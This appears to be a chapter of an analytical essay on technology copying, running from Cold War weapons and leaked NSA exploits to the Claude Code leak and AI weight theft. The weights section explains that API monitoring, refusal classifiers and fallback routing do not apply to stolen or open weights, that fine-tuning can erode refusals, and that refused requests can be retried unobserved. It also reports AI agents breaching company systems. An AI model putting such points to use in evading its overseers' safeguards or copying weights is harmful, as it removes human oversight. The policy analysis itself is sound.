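Computers followed a similar course. In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of machines that could all run the same programs. Towards the end of that decade, the Soviet Union and its allies decided to build a compatible family, the ES series, mainly to gain access to a large body of American software. Their engineers matched the instructions that IBM's machines executed, but designed much of the circuitry themselves around the components they could get. The copies worked, but the first models appeared in 1972, eight years after IBM announced System/360 and two years after it announced the successor, System/370.

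### China's engines for copied fighters

China began buying Su-27 fighters from Russia in the early 1990s, later assembled them under licence, and then built its own version, the J-11B, without a licence. The airframe caused relatively little difficulty, but the engine caused much more, even though China had hundreds of Russian AL-31 engines to examine. It had started work on an engine of similar size, the WS-10, in the late 1980s. The early production engines were unreliable, and China kept buying Russian ones through much of the 2010s. China's best fighter, the stealth J-20, entered service around 2017 with Russian engines. New J-20s switched to the WS-10 only around 2020, roughly three decades after work on it began.

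Turbine blades account for much of the difficulty of copying a fighter engine. The gas around them is hotter than the melting point of their alloy. They survive because the manufacturer casts each blade as a single crystal, runs cooling air through narrow passages inside it and covers it with a protective coating. A laboratory can analyse the alloy and map the passages, but it can't tell from the blade how quickly the foundry drew the mould out of the furnace, or how many bad castings it threw away before the process became reliable. The engine also has to survive hundreds of hours in these conditions, and engineers can establish its durability only by running engines for that long and seeing what breaks.

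### A prototype lithography machine

A lithography machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that do this with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which chipmakers use for the finest features of the most advanced chips. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China, although Chinese chipmakers own many of the company's older machines.

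*How China Built Its 'Manhattan Project' to Rival the West in AI Chips* (Reuters, December 2025) reported, citing people familiar with the work, that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and generated EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip. The builders had used parts from older ASML machines found on the second-hand market. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

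ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and chips made with its machines reached the market in 2019. If the Chinese team meets even the later of its two target dates, it will have gone from prototype to chips in about five years, while ASML took about eighteen. But the team may miss both dates, and a machine that makes some chips may still be too slow or unreliable for a commercial factory. Like the British laser builders, the team also learned from people who had already done the work, in this case its recruits, so its progress is weak evidence of what engineers could learn from parts alone.

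### Has complexity made copying harder?

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that copying military technology has become harder over the past century. They attribute this to an exponential increase in the complexity of weapons since the second industrial revolution of the late nineteenth century, which changed how countries produce weapons and made it harder to match the performance of the best ones. They think the effect is large enough to cancel out the help that copiers get from globalisation and modern communications. Their argument answers a common assumption in international relations that a rising country can catch up cheaply by using the leader's research.

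Complexity could make a sample harder to copy. A poor part makes a simple machine somewhat worse, but in a stealth fighter each change can upset something else. The shape affects the radar reflection, the engines heat the surrounding structure, and the software has to handle all of it. The maker learns about many of these conflicts only by building and testing. A copier can see the finished aircraft but can't easily see the problems its design solved, so he is likely to run into them again when he replaces a part. Much of the knowledge he lacks is therefore tacit. The Gillis' War on the Rocks article *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* quotes the former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

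Their first case is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with main guns all of the same large calibre. Germany commissioned a comparable ship, the *Nassau*, in 1909, and then challenged British superiority at sea.

The Gillis' second case is China's attempt to match American stealth fighters. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) lists what copiers could use. In 1962 a Soviet physicist published the explanation of how to reduce radar reflections, and American professors had published technical work on stealth since the 1980s. Serbia brought down an F-117 stealth aircraft in 1999, and Russia and China examined it extensively. China had also run a large espionage campaign since the 2000s. Yet the Gillis judged in 2019 that the United States was still unrivalled in stealth.

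The German and Chinese cases differ in more than the complexity of the weapon. Germany in 1906 was Britain's industrial equal, with an excellent steel industry and a modern navy. China in the 1990s was a poor country that had trouble making any reliable modern jet engine. A weaker copier would probably take longer even if the technology had not become more complex. To separate the two explanations, the Gillis would need a case in which an industrial equal tried to copy a very complex weapon. The Soviet bomb programme comes fairly close, and it took longer than the original, but the need to produce plutonium complicates that comparison too.

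Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) debated the article in *Correspondence*, which appeared in the same journal, and the Gillis answered their critics. Michael Horowitz later pushed for the American copy of the Shahed drone, a kind of weapon to which the thesis hardly applies. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects directly to the thesis's scope. It grants that the Gillis have a strong case for very advanced systems that draw on many industries. However, much of the spread that worries governments involves cruise and ballistic missiles, which many industrialised countries can build. For these, it suggests, political norms have more influence than technical difficulty.

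### China's aircraft since 2019

Events since 2019 have weakened the claim in the title of the Gillis' article more than its reasoning. China now mass-produces the J-20, and outside estimates put the fleet at around 300 by 2025, more than the number of F-22s the United States ever built. It publicly displayed a second stealth fighter, the J-35A, in November 2024. The following month, observers photographed two new tailless combat aircraft flying over Chinese cities, neither of which resembles anything in American service. China has also tested a more powerful engine, the WS-15, on the J-20.

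None of this proves that a J-20 is as hard to detect as an F-22, because both countries keep the relevant measurements secret. The F-22 entered American service in 2005 and the J-20 entered Chinese service around 2017, a lag of about 12 years, compared with three for the German battleship. By this rough measure, imitation has become slower, as the Gillis said. But a 12-year lag is still temporary, and a reader in 2019 who was reassured by their conclusion would have overestimated how long the American advantage would last.

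China seems to have closed much of the gap by building up its own industry, and its three decades of work on the WS-10 look much more like independent development than copying. Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) criticizes Western observers for being slow to give up the idea of China as a copycat, even as its own innovation has made it competitive or dominant in important industries. The Gillis could fairly answer that this supports their argument, since a country that has to develop its own engineers and suppliers is no longer free-riding. But a government that wants to stay ahead has little reason to care whether its rival caught up by copying or by learning.

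### Which products resist copying

Mansfield's imitators usually saved both time and money, and the American copy of the V-1 was quick too. The strongest claim in Gilli and Gilli's summary, that imitation no longer saves either, is therefore wrong as a general statement. It is more credible for products whose makers have pushed them close to a physical limit, such as fighter engines, stealth aircraft and leading-edge chips. Weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that modern American warheads were "near the cliff", meaning that small changes in materials or conditions could make them fail, while older and bulkier designs tolerated such changes better.

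How much variation a product tolerates may therefore matter more than how many parts it has. The B-29 had many parts, yet Tupolev's copy flew well even though his engineers had changed the thickness of the skin. A turbine blade is a single part but tolerates almost no such change. Complexity makes copying harder mainly when the parts also depend closely on one another. This argument is about manufacturing physical goods, and whether it also applies to AI models is a separate question.

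A product can also become easier to copy when suppliers start selling equipment that does the skilled work. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method for multiplying small samples of DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Now a laboratory buys a machine and trains staff to operate it. The computers that weapons designers had in the early 1970s likewise became ordinary commercial goods within about 20 years.

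Buying equipment shortens the learning but does not eliminate it. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq spent heavily on a nuclear weapons programme, searching the open literature thoroughly and buying specialised furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies. Mackenzie and Spinardi report that the Iraqis needed time to learn to use what they had bought, and that when they were defeated they still had unsolved problems both in producing the nuclear material and in designing the weapon.

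## Copying code: captured exploits and rewritten programs

Anyone who has a program's file can duplicate it in seconds, whereas someone copying a turbine blade has to rediscover the foundry's methods, because the blade shows few traces of them. The program's owner still has the original and may never notice that it was copied. The US government knew which B-29s had landed in the Soviet Union, but researchers discovered only in 2021 that a Chinese group had been using a copy of an American hacking tool since at least 2015.

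### Source code and machine code

Source code contains meaningful names and comments explaining what each part is for. The compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, normally discards the comments and most of the names. For example, a line that adds *cost* and *tax* to get *price* might become instructions that add the numbers at two places in memory and store the result in a third.

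A copier who has only the compiled program can run it, duplicate it and make small changes. To learn how it works, he can use a disassembler, which lists the instructions in readable form, or a decompiler, which reconstructs source code that could have produced them. The reconstruction may behave correctly, but he has to work out the purpose of each part himself. If he has the original source code, he can change whatever he likes, adapt the program to other machines and combine it with his own work, but he may still not know which designs the programmers tried and rejected.

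### EternalBlue after the leak

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make the program do something its owner does not allow. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to release exploits and other tools from the Equation Group, which security researchers believe is a hacking unit of the NSA. On 14 April 2017 the Shadow Brokers published a large collection that included EternalBlue, an exploit that could take over a Windows computer over a network. Microsoft had fixed the flaw on 14 March.

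The first global attack came on 12 May, 28 days after the leak, when a program called WannaCry began locking files and demanding payment in Bitcoin. Victims who paid did not get their files back. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) traces WannaCry's exploits to the NSA theft. Fortune (2017) reported that the attack locked over 200,000 computers. In December the White House blamed North Korea and said that it had reached more than 150 countries and put lives at risk in British hospitals.

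NotPetya followed on 27 June. The White House attributed it to the Russian military and called it the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. The security company ESET estimated that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), but the shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million. The Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) puts three victims' losses at nearly $1 billion, and CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* cites worldwide estimates of up to $10 billion.

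Those figures measure the damage from whole attacks, and the leaked exploit was one component of each. Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser, described WannaCry as cobbled together from several sources. He did not directly answer a reporter who asked whether North Korea could have managed without the leaked material. NotPetya combined EternalBlue with a tool that collected passwords from infected computers. Both governments already had capable hackers, so the leak probably saved them time and made their attacks spread further, but nobody has measured by how much.

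Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the theft to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The comparison understates how far a leak can spread, because anyone who downloaded the Shadow Brokers' files could use them, whereas a stolen missile arms one thief, who can fire it only once.

### Two exploits copied before the leak

Chinese hackers had obtained some of the American tools well before the Shadow Brokers published them. In *The Story of Jian*, Itkin and Cohen (2021), of the security company Check Point, examined an exploit that Microsoft had attributed to a Chinese group, APT31. It gave an intruder already inside a Windows computer full control of it. They found that the exploit was a replica of EpMe, an Equation Group exploit from 2013 or earlier. APT31 had compiled its version by October 2014.

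The two exploits arranged their data in memory identically and shared arbitrary values that didn't affect how they worked. One was a pair of characters that made no sense in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. APT31 must have had the compiled files of both the 32-bit and 64-bit versions. Itkin and Cohen think APT31 captured them during an American operation against a Chinese target or a network APT31 was watching, or by breaking into the Equation Group's own systems.

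APT31 doesn't seem to have fully understood what it had copied. The replica, which Check Point named Jian, contained code for Windows 2000, a system that never had the flaw. The code was left over from a related American exploit that did work on Windows 2000. The copiers had also started renumbering the values that stood for Windows service packs (bundles of updates) but stopped halfway, apparently for fear of breaking something. A leftover debugging message described the flaw as an "overflow", which it was not, though that could be a language error. Tupolev's engineers had likewise reproduced a repair patch on the B-29 out of fear of Stalin, but for APT31, reproducing what it didn't understand was the safest way to keep the exploit working.

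Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that the Buckeye group, also known as APT3, used Equation Group tools against a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016, a year before their release. Symantec did not know how the group had obtained the tools, but suggested that it might have rebuilt them from recorded network traffic.

*UPSynergy* (Lechtik and Grossman, 2019) presents evidence that Buckeye copied its exploit from recorded network traffic. A program normally generates some values afresh each time it connects to another computer, but Buckeye's exploit contained fixed values that looked copied from a recording, along with unused fragments of other messages. Buckeye had also searched for a new Windows flaw so that its exploit would work on more recent versions. The American Equation Group already had an exploit that worked on those versions, so Buckeye would have had little need to search if it had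 possessed that group's tools.

The other part of the attack was DoublePulsar, a back door that the exploit installed. Its code had to travel across the network to reach the victim, so a recording of the traffic would have contained it. Lechtik and Grossman concluded that Buckeye had probably reused the code unchanged inside its own layers of encryption.

They estimated that the group had spent "a fraction of the resources" needed to build the original, though they gave no figures. The rebuilt exploit was simpler in some ways, overwriting the victim's memory three times where the American one did so 24 times, but it was slightly more likely to crash the computer. According to Symantec, Buckeye had been using previously unknown flaws in its attacks since at least 2010. A less experienced group might have got nothing from the same recording.

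### An iPhone exploit kit with three users

Most later users of a finished exploit don't have to reconstruct anything. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces a kit of 23 iPhone exploits through three users in one year. In February 2025 Google captured parts of it in an operation by a surveillance vendor's customer. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group placed the same exploits on Ukrainian websites to attack selected visitors. At the end of the year criminals operating from China put the whole kit on many fake financial websites and used it to steal cryptocurrency from anyone who visited with a vulnerable iPhone.

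Each successive user chose targets less selectively. The criminals attacked visitors in any location, and they attached their own program for stealing money to someone else's exploits. They once deployed a debugging version by accident, and Google learned the names of the kit and its parts from it.

Google could not establish how the kit had passed between the groups, but thought its path suggested a "second hand" market for exploits. It did not name the developer. The code contained extensive comments in native English, which is only weak evidence of the developer's country. The comments also gave later owners some of the know-how that usually doesn't come with a copied machine. SecurityWeek's *Nation-State iOS Exploit Kit ‘Coruna’ Found Powering Global Attacks*, which also draws on separate work by the company iVerify, describes Russian state hackers as the original users, but Google reported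 an earlier user, the surveillance company's customer. Google warned that several groups now had techniques they could combine with newly discovered flaws.

Fifteen days later the Google Threat Intelligence Group published a report on DarkSword, which, like Coruna, was a set of iPhone exploits that several groups had adopted.

### Why a captured exploit loses its value

An exploit depends on a flaw in another company's product, which that company can fix. Both EpMe and Jian stopped working after Microsoft's March 2017 update, according to SecurityWeek. No similar fix could have grounded the Tu-4, and an AI developer can't disable a stolen copy of its model's weights this way.

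Copying an exploit also puts the original at risk. Lockheed Martin's security team caught Jian in use, probably against an American target, and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft's fix deprived the Equation Group of its own exploit. The code is non-rival in Romer's sense, but every use, especially a careless one, risks discovery, which can make the code useless to everyone who has it.

A fix protects only the computers it is installed on. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft's update, and NotPetya 105 days after. NotPetya could also reach updated computers if it found a working password on another machine in the same network. In January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw the Coruna kit, Apple closed the flaw that let it into the newest iPhones it could attack. By the time Google saw it, the kit no longer worked against fully updated phones, but enough people had old software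 to make it worth using.

The fix also helps attackers find the flaw. They can compare the program before and after the update, see what changed and infer what was wrong. Lechtik and Grossman used such a comparison to confirm the workings of the flaw Buckeye had discovered. Once an update is published, users therefore need to install it before attackers work out how to exploit the flaw.

### Rewriting the IBM PC's BIOS

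Hackers who steal an exploit have little reason to worry about copyright, but a company that wants to sell a compatible product has to avoid copying the original code. Copyright protects the text of a program but not the function it performs, so the makers of the first IBM PC clones wrote new code that behaved like IBM's.

IBM released the PC in August 1981. It had built the machine largely from parts anyone could buy, including Intel's processor, and Microsoft was free to license the operating system to other manufacturers. The main obstacle to copying the PC was the BIOS (basic input/output system), a small program, stored on a chip, that started the computer and connected the operating system to the hardware. IBM had printed the BIOS source code in a technical manual, so competitors could read it but not legally copy it. In 1984 IBM accused two manufacturers, Corona and Eagle, of copying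 it, and both agreed to stop.

Compaq, which announced its first PC in November 1982, used a method called a clean room. One team studied IBM's BIOS and wrote down exactly what it did, without including any of the code. A second team, whose members had never seen IBM's version, wrote a new program from that description. According to a widely repeated account, the work took 15 programmers several months and cost $1 million. Phoenix Technologies did the same and from 1984 sold its BIOS to other manufacturers, so they did not need to repeat the work.

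The BIOS was practical to rewrite this way because it occupied only eight kilobytes and other programs used it through a fixed set of requests with known results. The teams could also check their work by running popular software written for the IBM machine, as Friedman's codebreakers could check theirs by looking for readable Japanese. A clean room is meant to provide evidence that the new program is independent work. It costs more than ordinary copying because the second team can't look at the original code.

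### The leak of Claude Code

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, a program that lets the company's AI model, Claude, read and edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic normally distributes the program in a compressed form, with shortened names and no comments. That day's release also contained a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code to the original, and readers used it to recover about 512,000 lines in some 1,900 files. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging and said the release had exposed no customer data.

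Within hours, programmers posted copies on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Anthropic's takedown request at first removed about 8,100 repositories, including some that held only material the company had published deliberately. Anthropic then withdrew most of the request. Meanwhile, a developer named Sigrid Jin had used AI coding tools to rewrite the program overnight in another programming language, Python. A version in Rust followed. More than 100,000 GitHub users bookmarked the project, though this shows interest more than quality. According to the project's own description, the first Python version did not do everything the original did.

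Jin's rewrite was faster than a clean-room rewrite partly because it started from the leaked files, whereas Phoenix kept its programmers away from IBM's code. Whether changing the language makes such a program independent is a legal question, and a translation that follows the original closely would be hard to defend.

Claude Code sends its requests to Claude, a model that runs on Anthropic's computers, and the leaked files did not include the model's weights. Competitors could learn from the files how Anthropic instructs the model, which tools it gives the model and what features it was preparing. They could also connect a rewritten version of Claude Code to a different model, but how well it worked would then depend largely on that model's ability.

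### What AI does to the cost of a rewrite

Developers of other projects have reported their costs. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described an experiment in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler. They worked for about two weeks without internet access and produced 100,000 lines of code, and the model usage cost just under $20,000. The compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

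In the same month, the internet company Cloudflare said that one engineer had used AI to reproduce most of the programming interface of Next.js, a popular system for building websites. The work took him a week and cost about $1,100 in model use.

Both projects had reliable software to imitate. Carlini could find errors in the new compiler by compiling most of the files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. Cloudflare's engineer could use the tests that the developers of Next.js had written. The reported costs exclude the years of work that went into GCC and the Next.js tests, as well as the time Carlini spent designing the experiment. Even with all its optimisations switched off, GCC produced faster programs than Carlini's compiler, which also still needed GCC for one step in starting Linux.

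AI systems therefore seem to reduce the cost most when a computer can check the result automatically, because the system can then try, fail and correct itself thousands of times. Without good tests, the copier has to work out the requirements himself, and may learn that he missed one only after the new program loses a customer's data. An old banking program, for example, may contain thousands of exceptions that nobody has written down.

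AI also complicates the clean room, because the model may have read the original code during training. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a free program that detects how text is encoded, used Claude to rewrite it and released the result under a less restrictive licence. The original author objected that the maintainer knew the old code too well to call the new version independent. The maintainer replied that a comparison found almost no similarity between the two versions. Low similarity is good evidence against literal copying, but it doesn't measure what the maintainer or the model had learned from the original.

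The same systems can now help with compiled programs. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview could take a compiled program without its original names, reconstruct plausible source code and look for flaws in it. Anthropic was describing its own product, and the reconstructed code may be wrong in places, but a copier can test it by running it beside the original. If the method proves reliable, distributing only compiled code will protect companies less, and attackers will need less time to turn a published fix into an exploit.

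## Obtaining a model's weights

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can change the model the same way its developer does, by training it further. A copier has to reconstruct a compiled program's source code before he can change the program much, but weights have no source code to reconstruct, because nobody ever wrote them in readable form.

Companies that keep their weights private usually keep their models' size and structure secret too, so an open-weight model makes a better example. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. It was the largest model anyone could download when it came out in July 2026. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, reports scores near those of leading American models on many tests. Someone who stole a model of this size would need the same hardware as someone who downloaded Kimi K3 legally.

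### What the holder can do at once

Someone who has a model's weights can load them onto suitable chips, run inference software and get answers as good as those the developer gets. Loading the weights onto another set of chips creates a second instance that is just as capable.

He can also fine-tune the model for his own purposes. Adjusting every parameter takes a lot of memory, because the usual method stores about 16 bytes of working data for each one. For Kimi K3 that comes to about 45 TB. Low-rank adaptation, which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021, takes far less. It leaves each table of weights *W* unchanged and trains a small correction made from two thin tables, *B* and *A*, so that the model calculates with

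*W* + *BA*.

A table with 7,168 rows and 7,168 columns contains about 51 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the correction contains about 229,000, less than half a percent as many. The method cut the memory needed for training to about a third in the researchers' tests on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

Anyone who has the weights can also examine the model's internal calculations and ask it any number of questions, and could use the answers to train a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

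### What the file leaves out

A weights file consists of large labelled tables of numbers. Their shapes reveal much of the architecture, but some necessary settings are stored elsewhere. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few at a time. Each of these layers has 896 experts and selects 16 for every token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, a technical profile of the model, takes the settings from a separate configuration file. A thief who had only the tables could count the experts but wouldn't know how many the model selects for each token. He would also have to guess the formula that the model applies between one table and the next, including two constants that Moonshot set at 4 and 25.

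A thief might find the missing settings by trial and error, looking for readable sentences as the PURPLE codebreakers did. But several settings may be wrong at once, and a model with one slightly wrong setting may still produce fluent text while doing worse on difficult problems.

Instructions for using the model also matter. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to receive its earlier reasoning as input, so in a long conversation the user's software has to send back each previous reasoning trace along with the visible answer. Someone who has the weights but doesn't know this might send back only the answers, get poor results and not know why. The British laser builders had a similar problem with the position of a capacitor, although a single sentence of documentation solves the problem with Kimi K3.

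Moonshot supplied that documentation, releasing the weights with a technical report and its core infrastructure technologies, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Outsiders have added their own explanations, such as Diogenes's *Kimi K3*, which contains study notes and an inventory of the released components. Someone who stole a model's weights would have this much help only if they also stole the developer's code and internal documents.

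Even a complete and well-documented model doesn't include what its developer needs to build the next one. It lacks the training data and the training recipe, which covers the order of the data, the settings at each stage and the tasks used in reinforcement learning. It also lacks a record of the experiments that failed. The staff who ran those experiments and know which warning signs to take seriously still work for the developer.

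The information missing from a model's weights can be valuable. Moonshot claims that Kimi K3's new design made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for its predecessor, Kimi K2. Part of that gain comes from the architecture, which anyone who has the weights can study and reuse. Another part may come from training methods such as Per-Head Muon, a procedure for adjusting the weights that nobody could identify by looking at the finished model. Moonshot described this procedure, but a company that keeps its weights private would probably keep such methods private too.

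### Safeguards that stay behind

When customers use a model through an API, its owner can read their requests, run separate programs to detect dangerous ones, block the answers and ban the account. These safeguards operate on the owner's computers, outside the model, so they don't apply to someone who runs a copy on their own chips.

Moonshot encountered such safeguards when it compared its rivals' models with its own on 80 programming tasks, some of which involved cybersecurity and safety. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten tasks under its cybersecurity guard. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one, and another 13 triggered a fallback, in which the service passes the request to a different model. A fallback needs a second model and a program that decides when to switch, so someone with only a copy of the Fable 5 weights would have received Fable 5's own response to those 13 tasks.

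A copied model may still refuse many harmful requests, because developers train models to do so and this behaviour is part of the weights. But further training can weaken it, sometimes by accident, when the model is fine-tuned for a harmless purpose. Whoever holds the copy can also retry a refused request as often as they like without anyone noticing.

Open release has the same effect on safeguards as theft, but gives the weights to many more people. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* (2026) warns that Chinese companies' habit of releasing weights could spread dangerous capabilities to non-state actors, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) raises a similar concern. Kimi K3's licence restrains only people who intend to obey it or whom Moonshot can find and sue.

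### How large the file is

Moonshot stores most of Kimi K3's parameters at 4 bits each. If it stored all of them that way, the file size would be

2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 TB.

A one-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer the 1,400 GB of weights in about three hours. Accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, have their own fast memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB, so ten of them would barely hold the weights.

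The real file is somewhat larger. Each group of 32 parameters shares a scaling factor, which normally takes 8 bits in this format and raises the average to 4.25 bits per parameter. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot also left some parts of the model, including the attention layers, out of the 4-bit format. The published dimensions imply that the experts contain about 2.72 trillion parameters. Diogenes gives the model's total more precisely as 2.78 trillion. If the remaining parameters take 16 bits each, the whole model comes to about 1.56 TB. It would take about three and a half hours to transfer and need 12 H200s, but it would still fit on a pocket-sized drive.

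Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token, but the next token may need different experts, so the holder has to keep all of them in memory, along with data from the conversations. Suppliers usually sell accelerators in servers of eight, and two such servers with H200s provide about 2.26 TB of memory, leaving roughly 700 GB after the weights. At $3 an hour for each chip, renting both servers would cost about $1,150 a day. Newer chips have more memory, and Dell's catalogue lists one of its Nvidia B300 servers as compatible with the model.

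Private models may be larger. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) repeats a rumour that Anthropic's Mythos has 10 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, such a model would take up 5 TB, need 36 H200s to hold its weights and take about 11 hours to transfer over the same connection. Those requirements would stop a hobbyist, but probably not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

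### Why many users need many more chips

To produce a token, the chips read the active weights from memory and use them in a long series of multiplications. They can use the same weights for many conversations at once, so a second user adds much less to the cost than the first. The chips eventually reach a limit because each conversation takes up memory for the text so far, and each new token requires its own multiplications.

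DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, published figures in early 2025 that allow a rough estimate of Kimi K3's output speed per chip. Over one day, DeepSeek's service ran on an average of about 1,814 Nvidia H800 accelerators. It processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, or about 1,070 output tokens per second per chip. DeepSeek's models used 37 billion parameters per token. Kimi K3 uses 2.8 times as many, so each chip would generate about 380 tokens per second if speed falls in proportion.

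This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Newer chips are faster, and Kimi K3's design saves memory in long conversations. But DeepSeek had optimised its software carefully and spread the work over many servers, so a small installation would probably do worse.

| Purpose | Accelerators needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Holding Kimi K3's weights | 12 | 1.56 TB, with 141 GB per chip |
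| Running it on standard servers | 16 | Two servers of eight |
| Moonshot's recommended installation | 64 or more | SemiAnalysis |
| A million people using 20,000 output tokens each a day | About 600 | 380 tokens per second per chip |
| A million people using 1 million output tokens each a day | About 30,000 | 380 tokens per second per chip |

The last two rows are averages over a whole day, and a real service would need spare chips for busy hours. A person who asks a few hard questions might use 20,000 tokens, including the reasoning traces, while someone who leaves the model working on a large program could use a million. Estimating the computing power needed therefore requires knowing what users do with the model as well as how many there are.

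The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* cites a Reuters report that most users of open-weight models this large are unlikely to run them on their own hardware because of the cost. Moonshot sells access through its API at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A thief who wants to avoid the developer's monitoring can't buy access from the developer instead.

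Copying a model's weights doesn't require a factory, unlike copying the B-29 bomber. But a finished bomber included its own engines, while whoever copies a model has to supply chips and electricity for as long as they use it.

### Leaks and thefts so far

The best-known leak of a model's weights involved LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, in early March, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download them. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, and Meta had trained it for about three weeks on 2,048 accelerators. Within days, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that could run the smallest version on a laptop. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but many people already had one. In July Meta released the next generation,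 Llama 2, for anyone to download.

In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Its answers resembled those of models from the French company Mistral, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. Mistral had made the model by further training Llama 2. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning its weights had been rounded to save space. Users converted it back to a more precise format so that they could fine-tune it, but the conversion couldn't restore the precision lost in rounding.

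The Miqu leak came from someone with permission to use the model, and the LLaMA leak probably did too. But intruders stole the image model of NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, by breaking into its code repositories in October 2022. The model was soon circulating online.

Stolen weights from a frontier model would be far more valuable, but there is little public evidence that anyone has them. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (Reuters, autumn 2026) that few cases of weight theft by malicious actors have come to light. The article describes letters in which Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' China committee, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for details of their security and data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access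 their weights. Khanna warned that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI with one click.

His letters show that a senior legislator lacked this information, so the absence of public cases is only weak evidence that no thefts have occurred. A company may not notice a theft, and if it does, it has commercial reasons to stay quiet.

People have also stolen technical knowledge without taking a model's weights. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The documents he took described Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres. They could help a competitor build the computers for training a model, but they didn't include a trained model.

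More of the incidents reported in 2026 involved unauthorised access. On 7 April Anthropic offered Mythos to a small group of companies, including Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and used the model regularly since. They had not used it for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating access through an outside supplier and had seen no sign of a breach beyond that supplier's systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

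The forum users apparently had only a paying customer's access. Anthropic could cut them off once it found them, leaving them only the answers they had saved. If they had copied the weights, they could have kept using the model even after Anthropic found them.

*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, October 2026) describes another intrusion through outside software, this time by AI agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks on its own). The agents reportedly reached Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Reaching these systems is different from copying a model's weights, but an intruder may find passwords or documents there that help with the next step.

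### Does a shortage of chips protect the owner?

A thief with few chips can't run many instances of a stolen model. scaling01 argues that in an all-out race between the United States and China, it would matter whether a country had a million of the latest AI chips or only older ones, because chips limit how many instances it can run and how fast they run. China has too few chips. According to Transformer, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in 2026 that he needed 200,000 Huawei Ascend 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could offer him 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years.

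Liang was talking about training, which a company with stolen weights can skip. If each Huawei chip ran Kimi K3 at the estimated 380 tokens per second, 16,000 chips would generate about 6 million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 simultaneous sessions at 20 tokens per second each. A supply of chips far too small to train a frontier model could therefore run a stolen one at considerable scale.

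The thief may not need new chips, either, because a company that already serves a weaker model can load the stolen one onto the same machines. It may have to serve fewer customers if the stolen model is larger, and its engineers may have to rewrite the inference software if the original developer used different hardware. Both would cost the company money, but much less than training the model would.

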